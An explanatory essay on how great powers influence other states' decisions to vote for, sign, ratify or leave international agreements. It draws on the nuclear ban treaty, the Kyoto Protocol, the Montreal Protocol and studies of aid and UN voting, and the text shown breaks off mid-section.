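# How great powers shape participation in international AI agreements

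## What does joining an agreement involve, and where can a powerful state intervene?

In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against opening United Nations talks on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and "not to merely abstain". It also asked them to stay out of any talks that went ahead, according to *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016), a page by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

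Requests of this kind are a normal part of treaty diplomacy and sometimes come with threats, payments or promises of protection. They are relevant to AI agreements as well as weapons agreements, because governments use the same procedures for both. Participation means any formal step towards an agreement: voting for it, signing it, ratifying it, or publicly endorsing a text that is not legally binding.

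A great power is a state whose military, economic or technological weight lets it reward or punish many others. Today the great powers are mainly the United States, China and Russia. For the Cold War, the Soviet Union takes Russia's place, and the European Union counts when it acts as a single body. An ally is a state that has a mutual defence treaty with a great power. A state that is only politically close is a partner. Many allies rely on extended deterrence, which is a great power's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An ally could lose this protection, and the great power has a reason to care what the ally signs, because a treaty can forbid the ally to host the weapons or help with the plans the promise depends on. *Under pressure* (2016), a blog post from the physicians' campaign, reported that the American paper of 2016 named at least nine possible elements of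 a nuclear weapons ban that would directly affect commitments to allies in NATO and the Asia-Pacific.

### From the mandate to withdrawal

Most of the rules for making treaties come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties, which means receiving their signatures and ratifications. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains how the Secretary-General applies such rules in that role. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear ban) illustrates most of the steps, and went from mandate to entry into force in a little over four years.

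Many agreements begin with a vote on a negotiating mandate. In December 2016, the UN General Assembly decided in resolution 71/258 to convene a conference the following year to negotiate a legally binding prohibition on nuclear weapons (Caughley and Mukhatzhanova 2017, *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*). The Assembly's disarmament committee had passed the text in October by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions (Reif 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). A state that votes for a mandate does not commit to attending the talks or accepting their outcome. *Negotiations on a Nuclear Weapons Ban?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the resolution was "not a ban in and of itself". Great powers still fight over mandates because a mandate can settle the subject, the forum and the voting rule, and an opponent that loses the vote has to continue its opposition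 in a setting that others chose. At this stage, an outside power can lobby other states to vote against the mandate, sponsor a milder rival text, or insist that the talks go to a body where it holds a veto.

Attending the negotiation does not bind a government either. A great power in the room can trade concessions for softer wording, and one outside it can ask allies to raise its objections. It can also boycott the talks to lower the standing of the result, but then it leaves the drafting to others. Caughley and Mukhatzhanova describe a dispute over whether the nuclear ban treaty should forbid threats to use the weapons as well as their use. The chair's draft of May 2017 had no such clause. Chile, Ecuador and South Africa were among those who wanted one, and supporters hoped, among other things, that it would delegitimise deterrence. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland pointed to the UN Charter's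 general prohibition on threats of force. The final treaty does forbid threats of use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*. All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members had boycotted the talks, so the governments with most reason to resist the clause were not there to argue against it, though they might have lost the argument anyway.

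Adoption settles the wording of an agreement but does not bind any state to it. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adopting a text requires the consent of all the states that drew it up. At an international conference, the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. An outside power can try to prevent the text from getting the required majority or, where the rules allow it, block adoption by objecting.

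Signature is the first step that has legal consequences for the individual state, though these are small. When ratification has to follow, as it usually does, a signatory takes on no positive duties under the treaty. But Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it will not become a party. The United States used this point in its 2016 paper, warning that a ban could have an impact "prior to its entry into force". A reader quoted the passage beneath Joyner's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016), a post on a blog about arms control law. The same reader doubted that signature alone could override an ally's existing defence treaties, and the duty does look too narrow to disrupt ordinary military cooperation. However, a state that signed and then, for example, accepted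 new nuclear weapons on its soil would have a weak legal case. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without special authorisation, so an outside power that wants to hurry or delay a signature has only a few people to persuade.

A state that ratifies an agreement consents to be bound by it. According to the United Nations handbook, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass any laws they need, and there is generally no deadline. Even after a vote in the national parliament, the government must deposit a formal instrument with the depositary to complete ratification. States that never signed can usually accede instead, which has the same effect in a single step. An outside power that wants to keep a signatory from ratifying can use the gap to lobby legislators, wait for a change of government, or simply rely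 on the government not to act. NTI, which stopped updating its page in April 2026, lists 73 states that have ratified or acceded to the nuclear ban and 26 that have signed without ratifying. The list does not show whether those 26 are under pressure, short of lawyers or merely slow.

Entry into force is the moment when the treaty becomes law for the states that have consented to it. The drafters choose the condition, and their choice decides who can hold the treaty up:

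- The nuclear ban needed any 50 ratifications, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court any 60. No single state could stop either one.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs the ratification of every state on a list in its annex, so that each of them has a veto. Twenty years later, as CSIS notes, a UN working group was still naming its entry into force among the steps to be taken.
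- The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 required, for definitive entry into force, 12 producer governments with at least 60 per cent of the total votes in its annex, and 10 consumer governments with 60 per cent of world imports. A rule of that type gives large traders more weight than small ones, and a few of them together can keep the total below the threshold.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. A great power that dislikes an agreement may still not want to ignore it, for two reasons. First, if its allies join, their new duties can obstruct what it wants to do with them. Second, Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to become binding on outsiders as customary international law, so a great power that rejects the rule has some interest in keeping the membership small and its own objections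 on record.

A reservation is a statement by which a state, when it signs or ratifies a treaty, excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for itself. A reservation can let an ally join a treaty and still protect an arrangement with its great power, and an outside power can urge the ally to make one. Some treaties, such as the Rome Statute, forbid reservations. An ally must then accept the whole text or stay out, and a great power that wants an exception must get it into the text during the negotiation. Even where reservations are allowed, they must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other members can object within twelve months, unless the treaty sets a different rule. The treaty still applies between the objecting and reserving states unless the objector says otherwise.

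Most treaties state how a party may leave. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. A party to the nuclear ban treaty may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give twelve months' notice and remains bound for as long as it is in an armed conflict. In October 2020 the United States urged states to withdraw their ratifications of the ban. NTI's chronology puts the request shortly before the fiftieth ratification, which the treaty needed to enter into force. The timing made sense because each withdrawal would have lowered the count. Jamaica, Nauru and Honduras ratified on 23 and 24 October, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021. Withdrawals do much less damage after entry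 into force, because under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start.

### Binding and non-binding texts, majority and consensus

All of these steps are part of joining a treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A text called a protocol or a pact may therefore be a treaty if the states meant it to create legal obligations.

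A General Assembly resolution on a subject such as disarmament or artificial intelligence is a recommendation to governments. The Assembly can instruct the UN itself, for example to hold a conference or set up a panel, but a state that votes for a resolution takes on no legal duty to follow it. A summit declaration is even looser. The host and a few governments usually draft it, others endorse it, and a later government can drop it without notice. Neither text needs ratification, so the executive can normally decide alone, within days, whether to support it.

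A government gives up little by joining a non-binding text, so a reluctant one is easier to persuade, but it can also abandon the commitment easily. A great power that objects to such a text may do better to change the wording than to campaign against the signatories. Such texts also make influence hard to measure, because an endorsement is weak evidence of what the state would do if the commitment required more of it.

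The voting rule matters as much as the legal form. In a forum that decides by majority, a text can pass over the objections of the most powerful states. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a text by objecting, though a state that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent. The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Disarmament Briefing Paper* describes the consensus rule as "amounting to a requirement of unanimity" and notes that the nuclear-weapon states have used the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body, to block talks on eliminating their arsenals. Talks on autonomous weapons also work by consensus. Supporters of a nuclear ban went to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority, and they secured a treaty there, but without the states that have nuclear weapons.

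The two rules put pressure on different governments. A great power with a veto can stop a text alone, and allies who share its view can let it take the blame. In a majority forum it needs votes, and its allies are the obvious governments to ask. A request like the one of October 2016 therefore makes more sense in the General Assembly than in the Conference on Disarmament.

### Aims of pressure, and the difference between alignment and influence

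A great power may want to bring a state into an agreement, keep it out, weaken the text, or make a member leave. Some of these efforts are easier to observe than others. If pressure makes a state join or leave, the change appears on a public list with a date. But a state that stays out looks the same whether it gave in to a threat or never meant to join. Pressure on the text is also often hidden, unless a delegation publishes the drafts. These aims can conflict. A government may accept weaker wording to bring a great power in, but the great power may stay out anyway and the weaker wording remain.

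The law offers states little protection against any of this. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if someone procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. Other articles cover bribery of a state's representative and threats against the representative personally. None of these provisions covers economic or political pressure. A separate statement from the Vienna conference, the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion* (United Nations, 1969), condemns such pressure in the conclusion of treaties. However, it is not part of the Convention and does not make a treaty void. Article 52 also does not help a state that has yielded to a demand to stay out, because that state has given no consent for a court to set aside.

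A state can apply pressure without changing what another state does. Two states are aligned when they act alike, for whatever reason, but one has influenced the other only if the other would have acted differently without it. Suppose that two allies vote against a ban on some weapon, one because its army depends on the weapon and the other because a factory in a marginal constituency makes the parts. Their votes align, but neither has influenced the other. Influence can also occur without alignment. If a government wants to vote yes but abstains to placate a protector that votes no, it has been influenced even though the two votes differ.

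Influence is usually harder to establish. In August 2016, the UN working group on disarmament voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend talks on a nuclear ban. NTI reports that all 22 votes against came from allies of the United States, which had not attended the group. Australia had asked for the vote, and a spokesman called it "the most effective way to register our opposition", according to Arms Control Today's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations*. The American paper came two months later, so it cannot have caused Australia's actions. But Australia relies on American nuclear protection, and a government in that position may work out what its protector wants without being told. Establishing influence requires knowing what the ally would have done without the alliance, which a voting record does not show.

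## By what means does a great power change another state's decision?

A government that is deciding whether to join an agreement compares its position inside with its position outside, and a great power can alter either one. Four quantities describe most of what it can do. G is the state's own net gain from joining, compared with staying out. S is any side payment, meaning a benefit outside the agreement, such as aid or a trade concession. L is the loss that a great power threatens to impose if the state joins, and p is the chance, as the government sees it, that the great power will carry out the threat. The state joins if

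G + S > p × L

Suppose that joining is worth 10 to a state, nobody offers a side payment, and a great power threatens to impose a loss of 60 if the state joins. If the government puts the chance of punishment at 0.1, the expected loss is 6, which is less than 10, so the state joins. At a chance of 0.3, the expected loss is 18 and the state stays out. The decision changes at a chance of one in six, so a great power can sometimes keep a state out merely by looking more determined to punish it, without making a larger threat. At a chance of 0.3, a supporter of the agreement could still bring the state in, but only with a side payment worth more than 8.

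If the great power wants the state to join, it threatens a loss for staying out. The expected loss, p × L, then counts in favour of joining, so the state joins if G + S + p × L is greater than zero.

The rule helps show which quantity each kind of pressure acts on, but real governments do not calculate this neatly. Ministries disagree about G, nobody knows p, and a government may fear a small chance of disaster more than the multiplication implies.

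### Threats

A threat works through the size of the threatened loss (L) and the target's estimate of the chance that it will be imposed (p). If the threat succeeds, the great power never has to carry it out, but making the target believe it is difficult. The economist Scott Barrett points out in his 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that punishing another state usually harms the punisher as well, and more so when the punishment is larger. A great power therefore cannot make a threat more effective just by making it bigger. If it doubles the threatened loss from 60 to 120, and the target responds by lowering its estimate of the chance from 0.3 to 0.05, the expected loss falls from 18 to 6 and the state joins the agreement despite the threat.

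Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, a country that missed its target was to lose access to the trade in emission permits. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, explains why the other members had little reason to enforce this penalty. If the offender sold permits, buyers would have to pay more for theirs. If it bought them, sellers would lose revenue. The offender could also threaten to leave before the next round of targets unless the others gave it a generous one. The penalty was for breaking the rules, not for staying out, but Barrett thinks the two problems are connected, since a state that loses little by leaving can escape any penalty for non-compliance.

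A threat fails if the target thinks it is a bluff, or if the target wants the agreement enough to accept the loss. The great power must then back down or carry out a punishment that also harms itself. Punishment comes too late to prevent that state from joining, though it may make the next state more likely to believe the threat. The American aid cut-offs over the International Criminal Court are the best-known example of a great power carrying out such a threat.

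### Payments, and Russia's ratification of Kyoto

A side payment makes joining more attractive to the target state. Unlike a threat, it costs the most when it succeeds. It also encourages other states to hold out for payments, and the payer may be paying a state that would have joined anyway. A side payment fails if the target doubts that the payer will deliver or expects a better offer by waiting.

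The Kyoto Protocol is a well-documented case. It could enter into force only once industrialised countries that together produced 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. After the United States abandoned the protocol in 2001, Russia, with 17.4 per cent, was the only remaining state with enough emissions to meet the threshold, according to *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007), which draws on interviews with fourteen people in Moscow and Washington.

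Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol looked cheap for Russia. The treaty limited its emissions to their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had cut them by an estimated 30 per cent by 2000. Economists at the campaign group Environmental Defense calculated that even if the economy doubled by 2012, Russia would use only 86 per cent of its allowance. It could sell the rest, although the American withdrawal had removed much of the demand. In 2001, estimates of Russia's income from permits ranged from 4 to 35 billion dollars a year. By 2004, one consultancy put it at between 150 million and 2 billion. Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's chief economic adviser, argued that the limit would choke growth, but most economists disagreed.

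The prime minister announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but two years later it still had not. In December 2003 Illarionov told reporters that Russia could not ratify the protocol in its present form, and said he was repeating what Putin had told European representatives. In *Russia Isn't Bluffing on Kyoto*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group opposed to the protocol, took this to be Russia's real position.

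Over the same period Russia was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), where any member can demand its own terms from an applicant. In October 2003 the European Union, Russia's largest trading partner, had set six conditions, all about opening the Russian energy market, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. Its main complaint was that cheap domestic gas gave Russian exporters an unfair advantage. In April 2004 Anders Aslund, an economist at the Carnegie Endowment, publicly suggested that Russian ratification of Kyoto could be the key to settling the dispute.

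The EU and Russia agreed terms for Russia's entry to the WTO on 21 May 2004, at a summit in Moscow. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reports that the EU dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels. Russia promised to raise the price of gas for industrial users from 27 or 28 dollars per thousand cubic metres to between 49 and 57 dollars by 2010. Western European countries were paying 110 dollars at the time. Russia refused to break up the export monopoly of Gazprom, the state-dominated gas company. Putin told reporters that the EU's concessions "cannot but have a positive effect" on Moscow's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol and that Russia would speed up ratification, but he would not give a date and said Russia still had concerns. RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004) reports that the government sent the protocol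 to parliament on 7 October. Russia ratified it on 5 November, and it entered into force in February 2005.

Neither the EU nor Russia ever acknowledged a deal to exchange WTO support for ratification. Putin said at the summit that the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*, but he then connected them himself. Two other statements are better evidence of a link than the timing. The day before the summit, the *Moscow Times* quoted Russia's envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, as saying that ratification would depend on whether Russian interests were satisfied in other areas, such as the WTO. Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between and suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world prices for gas.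 The EU did stop insisting. Golub's employer wanted ratification and may have exaggerated its own part, but his account fits the terms that the two sides signed.

Russia may have had other reasons to ratify. It had little to lose, and it had said long before the EU gave way on gas that it would ratify. European leaders had also lobbied Putin personally, and several people whom Henry and Sundstrom interviewed thought he wanted to show solidarity with Europe. Henry and Sundstrom accept that image mattered, but they argue that it cannot explain the delay, since a president who cared mainly about looking cooperative would have ratified earlier. They think Putin kept the outcome uncertain to win concessions, and that the WTO terms were the deciding factor.

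This seems the most plausible reading. It gives stronger support to the claim that the EU's agreement on WTO accession affected when Russia ratified than to the claim that Russia would otherwise have stayed out for good. Russia also received less than WTO membership. It still had to agree terms with the United States and China, and the EU's trade commissioner thought accession unlikely before 2006, according to Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004). Russia could bargain as it did because the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without it. A small ally whose ratification is one of fifty can expect much less in return.

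### Fear of losing protection

An ally may give up an agreement without being threatened, because it worries that its protector would otherwise be less willing to defend it. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that states in an alliance fear both abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict over interests they do not share. Supporting an ally makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely, and holding back does the reverse.

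For a state under extended deterrence, abandonment could mean facing a nuclear-armed neighbour alone. The loss, L, is then so large that even a small probability of abandonment, p, can change the state's decision. If joining an agreement brings a gain of 10 and abandonment a loss of 1,000, a one-in-fifty chance of abandonment gives an expected loss of 20, which is enough to keep the state out. A protector can therefore get a good deal of compliance from a few remarks that cast doubt on the alliance's future, and sometimes an ally complies out of fear of abandonment when the protector has said nothing.

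A security guarantee is valuable to the protector because allies and enemies believe it, and each hint that the guarantee depends on an ally's vote makes it less believable. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note that restraining an ally is also risky because the ally may come to doubt the relationship and leave. An ally that has lost confidence may also build its own weapons, which may be the outcome the protector most wants to avoid.

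Fear of abandonment fails as a means of influence when the ally believes that its protector has no real choice but to defend it. Snyder argued that the dilemma constrains allies less in a bipolar system, where two great powers face each other, than in a multipolar one with several. He thought this weaker constraint was a major reason why quarrels within NATO persisted at the time. A likely explanation is that the United States could not let western Europe fall to the Soviet Union whatever it thought of European policies, so its allies could disagree with it fairly safely. If so, the same ally may be much easier to pressure in one decade than in another, and one cannot tell which from the size of its army or economy. Snyder's cases, from European diplomacy before 1914 and NATO in the early 1980s, concern how allies deal with their adversaries, so applying his argument to treaty signatures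 extends it.

### Making the alternative worse

A great power can also change the consequences of staying out of an agreement. Lloyd Gruber, another political scientist, calls this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World*. If a few powerful states can set up an arrangement that benefits them even without the others, the others can no longer keep the old situation. They can join the new arrangement or stay outside it, and both may leave them worse off than before. Gruber therefore thinks scholars are wrong to infer, as they usually do, that all members benefit from an international arrangement because they joined it voluntarily.

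Suppose a state's position is worth 0 before anyone signs. Two large neighbours then conclude an agreement that diverts trade away from the state, and its position falls to −10. Joining would raise it to −4. The state joins because that is 6 better than staying out (G = 6 in the decision rule), although it is still 4 worse off than before the agreement. Its signature therefore does not show that its government prefers the agreement to having no agreement at all.

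Mexico's path to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) looks like an example of a great power changing a state's decision by making a deal with another country. In the autumn of 1989 President Carlos Salinas said that Mexico should stay out of the trade deal between the United States and Canada because its economy was so different from theirs. By the spring of 1990 his representatives were in Washington to discuss joining, according to The New York Review of Books. Salinas explained that the world was changing quickly and that he had to follow its rhythm. *No Turning Back*, a chapter from the Brookings Institution, also traces Mexico's request to the deal between its neighbours. But it adds that Mexico wanted to lock in its own market reforms, in which case NAFTA may have been attractive in its own right. Both explanations could be true, and the change of position alone cannot show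 how much each mattered.

The drawback of this method is that the great power has to build the arrangement first and make it work without the states it hopes to attract. The method fails if the arrangement needs those states, as the Kyoto Protocol needed Russia, or if the outsiders can form a rival group. It also fails for agreements that require restraint. When some countries cut their emissions, the others get a cleaner atmosphere without cutting theirs, so staying out becomes more attractive as membership grows.

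### Measures against states that stay out

Treaties can deal with this problem by penalizing states that stay out. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), the most common provisions on non-parties either require members to encourage others to join, which imposes no penalty on those that refuse, or restrict members' trade with non-parties that do not conform to the treaty's requirements.

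The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the standard example. It bans members from trading the chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. Its drafters also planned to ban trade in products that are made with the chemicals but don't contain them, but experts found this impractical and the members never adopted it. According to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified the protocol by 1997.

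Barrett argues that the trade ban changed the kind of decision each government faced. Without the ban, every state would prefer to carry on as before while the others protect the ozone layer. Under the ban, a state that stays out loses few of its trading partners for these goods when the group is small but most of them when it is large, so once enough states have joined, the rest prefer to join too. The threat was credible because carrying it out also served the members' interests. If they had kept trading with outsiders, production would have moved abroad and their own cuts would have achieved less.

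From 1990 the protocol's rich members also agreed to cover the extra costs that poor members incurred in complying, and by 2009 they had contributed more than 2.5 billion dollars. The agreement itself provided these payments, so they count towards G rather than S. Barrett thinks they made the trade ban legitimate, since a poor country that joined was no worse off than if there had been no treaty. He contrasts this with a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in June 2009, which would have let the president make importers buy permits for goods from countries without similar climate policies. Barrett expected this to lack legitimacy and perhaps start a trade war, because one country would have judged all the others.

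Members that use trade restrictions lose some trade themselves and risk a legal challenge. Barrett thought in 1999 that the Montreal ban broke the WTO principle of non-discrimination, although no country had complained. The restrictions also have to fit the problem. Banning a refrigerant at the border is easy, but working out the emissions behind every traded product is almost impossible, and a country will not reorganise its whole economy to protect a small export sector. A more basic objection is that sanctions can also impede cooperation, as *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* shows using game theory. Sanctions make it cheaper for a country to act alone, and a country that would act alone anyway presumably has less to bargain with.

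### Changing or replacing the text

A great power that cannot get a state to accept an agreement's text may be able to get the text changed. Weaker obligations raise G for a reluctant state, and an exemption for existing alliances can bring L close to zero. After the United States withdrew from Kyoto, the remaining parties eased the limits for Canada, Japan and Russia by giving them a generous allowance for carbon that forests and soils absorb. This made ratification more attractive to all three, as Barrett notes, but also made the total cut in emissions smaller. Russia had therefore already won better terms in the agreement when the EU made its separate concession.

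Some states have more say over an agreement's wording than others. In the 2004 chapter *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber argues that an institution's design will mostly reflect the preferences of those who are least unhappy without it, or who can make the existing situation impossible to keep. A state that can walk away can ask for more, and it can also start a rival text that governments under pressure can sign without offending their protector.

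Rewriting an agreement to win participation weakens its substance. Barrett remarks that the easy way to get countries to participate is to ask them to change very little, and he thinks the Kyoto Protocol mostly did this. Rewriting fails when a state objects to something other than the text, or when its negotiators cannot speak for the people who decide. The Clinton administration helped draft Kyoto, but ratification needed 67 votes in the US Senate and the protocol had little domestic support.

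### When states wait for one another

The decision rule treats each state separately, but governments watch each other, so pressure on one can change what the others do. Suppose there are five states. The first will join whatever happens, the second once one other state has joined, the third once two have, and so on. Each state that joins then prompts the next, until all five are members.

Now suppose a great power presses only the first state, which will then join only after one other state has. All five would still be willing to belong to an agreement of five, but the first state is now waiting for the second and the second for the first, so none of them joins. If the great power had instead pressed the fifth state into refusing to join at all, the other four would still have joined.

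The first two states can restore the agreement by signing together, since each then has the one partner it requires. The third state sees two members and joins, followed by the fourth and fifth. If stronger pressure made the first state demand two partners, three states would have to sign together. If pressure kept the first state out completely, no joint signature would help, because any group of the remaining four would include a state that wanted more partners than the group could provide.

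A threshold for entry into force has much the same effect, because an early ratifier does not risk being bound alone. Governments can make conditional offers for the same reason. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if the United States and other industrialised countries accepted the same target. Barrett observes that such offers had not worked in climate talks, and attributes this to the lack of any means of enforcing what states agreed. Another weakness is that a ratification threshold delays only the obligations, so a hostile great power can still penalise the first signatory on the day it signs.

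The example is deliberately fragile, because each state waits for exactly one more state to join than the one before it did. In a real negotiation, several governments may be willing to go first, in which case pressuring any one of them would achieve little.

### Pressure that nobody sees

Barrett notes that a trade sanction that works well is never imposed. Similarly, an ally may guess its protector's wishes and comply before any threat is made, as Australia may have done before the UN vote of August 2016, so there is no threat to record. Suppose ten allies would each like to sign a treaty, but eight expect punishment and quietly decide against it. The great power then has to threaten only the other two, and one of them signs anyway. An observer would count two threats and one success, but the great power has kept nine states out.

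Visible threats are a poor measure of a great power's influence. They are mostly made against governments that were hardest to persuade or had misjudged their protector, so they usually succeed less often than pressure as a whole and lead observers to underestimate influence. Observers can also overestimate it if a great power takes credit for keeping out a state that never intended to join.

Anticipated pressure is a risky explanation because, if a threat counts as evidence of influence and the absence of a threat counts as evidence of even more, no evidence could count against the claim. For example, Barrett believes the Montreal trade ban changed behaviour without ever being used, and his reasoning is good. But he also says the conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually favourable, since substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap and the companies that made the old chemicals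 were best placed to sell the new ones. Many states might have joined without the ban.

Cabinet papers that discuss the protector's likely reaction would be strong evidence that an ally gave way in advance. A change in the ally's policy soon after the protector changed its own position would also be strong evidence, if nothing else explained it.

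## Do votes and ratifications follow aid and alliances?

Governments rarely publish documents showing that they gave in to a protector, so researchers have mostly looked for influence in voting records and aid budgets. Most of the data comes from the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state votes on the same texts many times a year. Since the mid-1980s, American law has required the State Department to list the votes it considers important, and the American aid agency to take each country's record on those votes into account. In *Democracy and Multilateralism*, Carter and Stone (2014) describe buying votes as official policy.

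A correlation between aid and votes is weak evidence of influence, because the two governments may share interests. The aid may also come after the votes, as thanks for support that the United States would have had anyway. And if a donor directs aid to governments that are drifting away from it, aid will rise where agreement is falling, so vote buying may look ineffective even when it works. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2020) reports Woo and Chung's finding that, after the Cold War, countries whose voting had moved away from the United States tended to get more American aid.

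### The price of a Security Council seat

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, so a vote there is worth more than one in the General Assembly. The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members for two-year terms, and a departing member cannot stand again immediately. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this rotation to test whether a seat brings in more aid. They compared the aid each developing country received in its Council years with the aid it received in other years, from 1946 to 2001. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as size or a long friendship with the United States.

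American aid to a country was 59 per cent higher while it sat on the Council. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. Aid from UN agencies was 8 per cent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

To test whether countries win both a Security Council seat and more aid because they have become more prominent, Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest such articles, but nearly 170 per cent more in the third with the most. Growing prominence does not explain this difference well, because governments plan their campaigns for a seat years ahead and cannot know whether their term will coincide with a crisis.

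The timing of the aid is also consistent with payment for votes. The percentages below are converted from Kuziemko and Werker's estimates, which compare the American aid a country receives each year with its usual level.

| Year | Change in American aid | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | No |
| Year of election | +52% | At the 10% level |
| First year on the Council | +55% | No |
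| Second year on the Council | +104% | At the 1% level |
| First year after leaving | +22% | No |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | No |

The extra money mostly stopped after a country's term ended, which suggests that the seat had done more than draw attention to the country's poverty.

Kuziemko and Werker, however, measured aid, not votes. Their results are good evidence that the United States pays Council members, but a member may take the money and vote as it already intended to. Members that refuse to side with the United States can lose American aid, as Yemen did after it declined to support the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf crisis.

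Aid may also help donors win seats on the Security Council. According to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), states that give more aid are more likely to be elected. The General Assembly elects Council members by secret ballot, so a donor cannot easily punish a recipient that votes for someone else. Goodwill may explain the pattern, or donors may win because they are richer states with larger diplomatic services to run a campaign.

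### Which aid goes with General Assembly votes

Some types of aid are more useful than others for buying votes. A government can spend budget support largely as it likes, but has little choice over how to spend a grant for a particular road or clinic. In *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) therefore separated American aid by type and compared each type with the votes of 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They measured agreement as the share of votes on which a country did the same as the United States, including abstaining. Agreement averaged 22 per cent.

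To deal with shared interests and reverse causation, Dreher and colleagues needed changes in American aid that had nothing to do with votes. They used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which have a reputation for giving according to need. Donors often favour the same countries, so aid from these four partly predicts American aid. Dreher and colleagues used only the predictable part of American aid to estimate its effect on votes. This method, called instrumental variables, works if aid from the four donors is connected to how often a country votes with the United States only through American aid.

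On this estimate, extra programme aid worth 1 per cent of a recipient's GDP raised its voting agreement with the United States by 2.1 percentage points. Programme aid covers budget support, food aid and debt relief, and budget support accounted for most of the result. Project aid had no clear effect. On the votes that the State Department listed as important, the effect of programme aid was 5.6 points, as one would expect if the United States was paying for votes it cared about.

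These effects are modest for most countries. The average recipient got programme aid worth 0.22 per cent of its GDP. Doubling that aid would have raised agreement on all votes by only about half a percentage point. Aid can matter much more to a very small economy. Dreher and colleagues note that donors may favour small states because their votes are cheap.

The estimated effect also depends on the method. A simple comparison gives 0.6 points for each 1 per cent of GDP in aid. A model that accounts for a country's votes in the two previous years gives an immediate effect of about 0.2 points, which would build up to roughly 1 point if the aid continued. All three estimates are positive, but the largest uses aid from the four smaller donors to predict American aid, and that aid is only a weak predictor. The largest estimate could also be misleading if all the donors rewarded the same political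 change. For example, a country that had just left the Soviet bloc might have received more money from all of them and voted more like the United States for its own reasons.

Dreher and colleagues repeated the analysis for the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies and found no reliable pattern. These countries may not have tried to buy votes, or may have tried and failed.

The evidence on China mostly concerns where its aid goes. Beijing publishes little about individual projects, so researchers have to piece the figures together from news reports and other public records. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) found that China's more generous aid to Africa went mainly where its foreign policy interests lay, while economic interests better explained its commercial lending. With such a pattern, China could be paying for support or just helping friends.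 According to *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, a draft paper by Heraty and Kilby, Brazys and Dukalskis (2017) studied how China gets governments to move towards its position on votes that the Assembly repeats from year to year. Repeated votes are a better test because researchers can see a government change its mind on much the same question.

### When governments expect to be punished

When a threat works, there is no punishment to observe, so Carter and Stone modelled what governments expected. They used aid data from 1985 to 2001 and 14,337 votes by 136 recipients of American aid, all on resolutions that the State Department had listed as important. In their model, a country first votes with or against the United States, and the United States then decides whether to change its aid.

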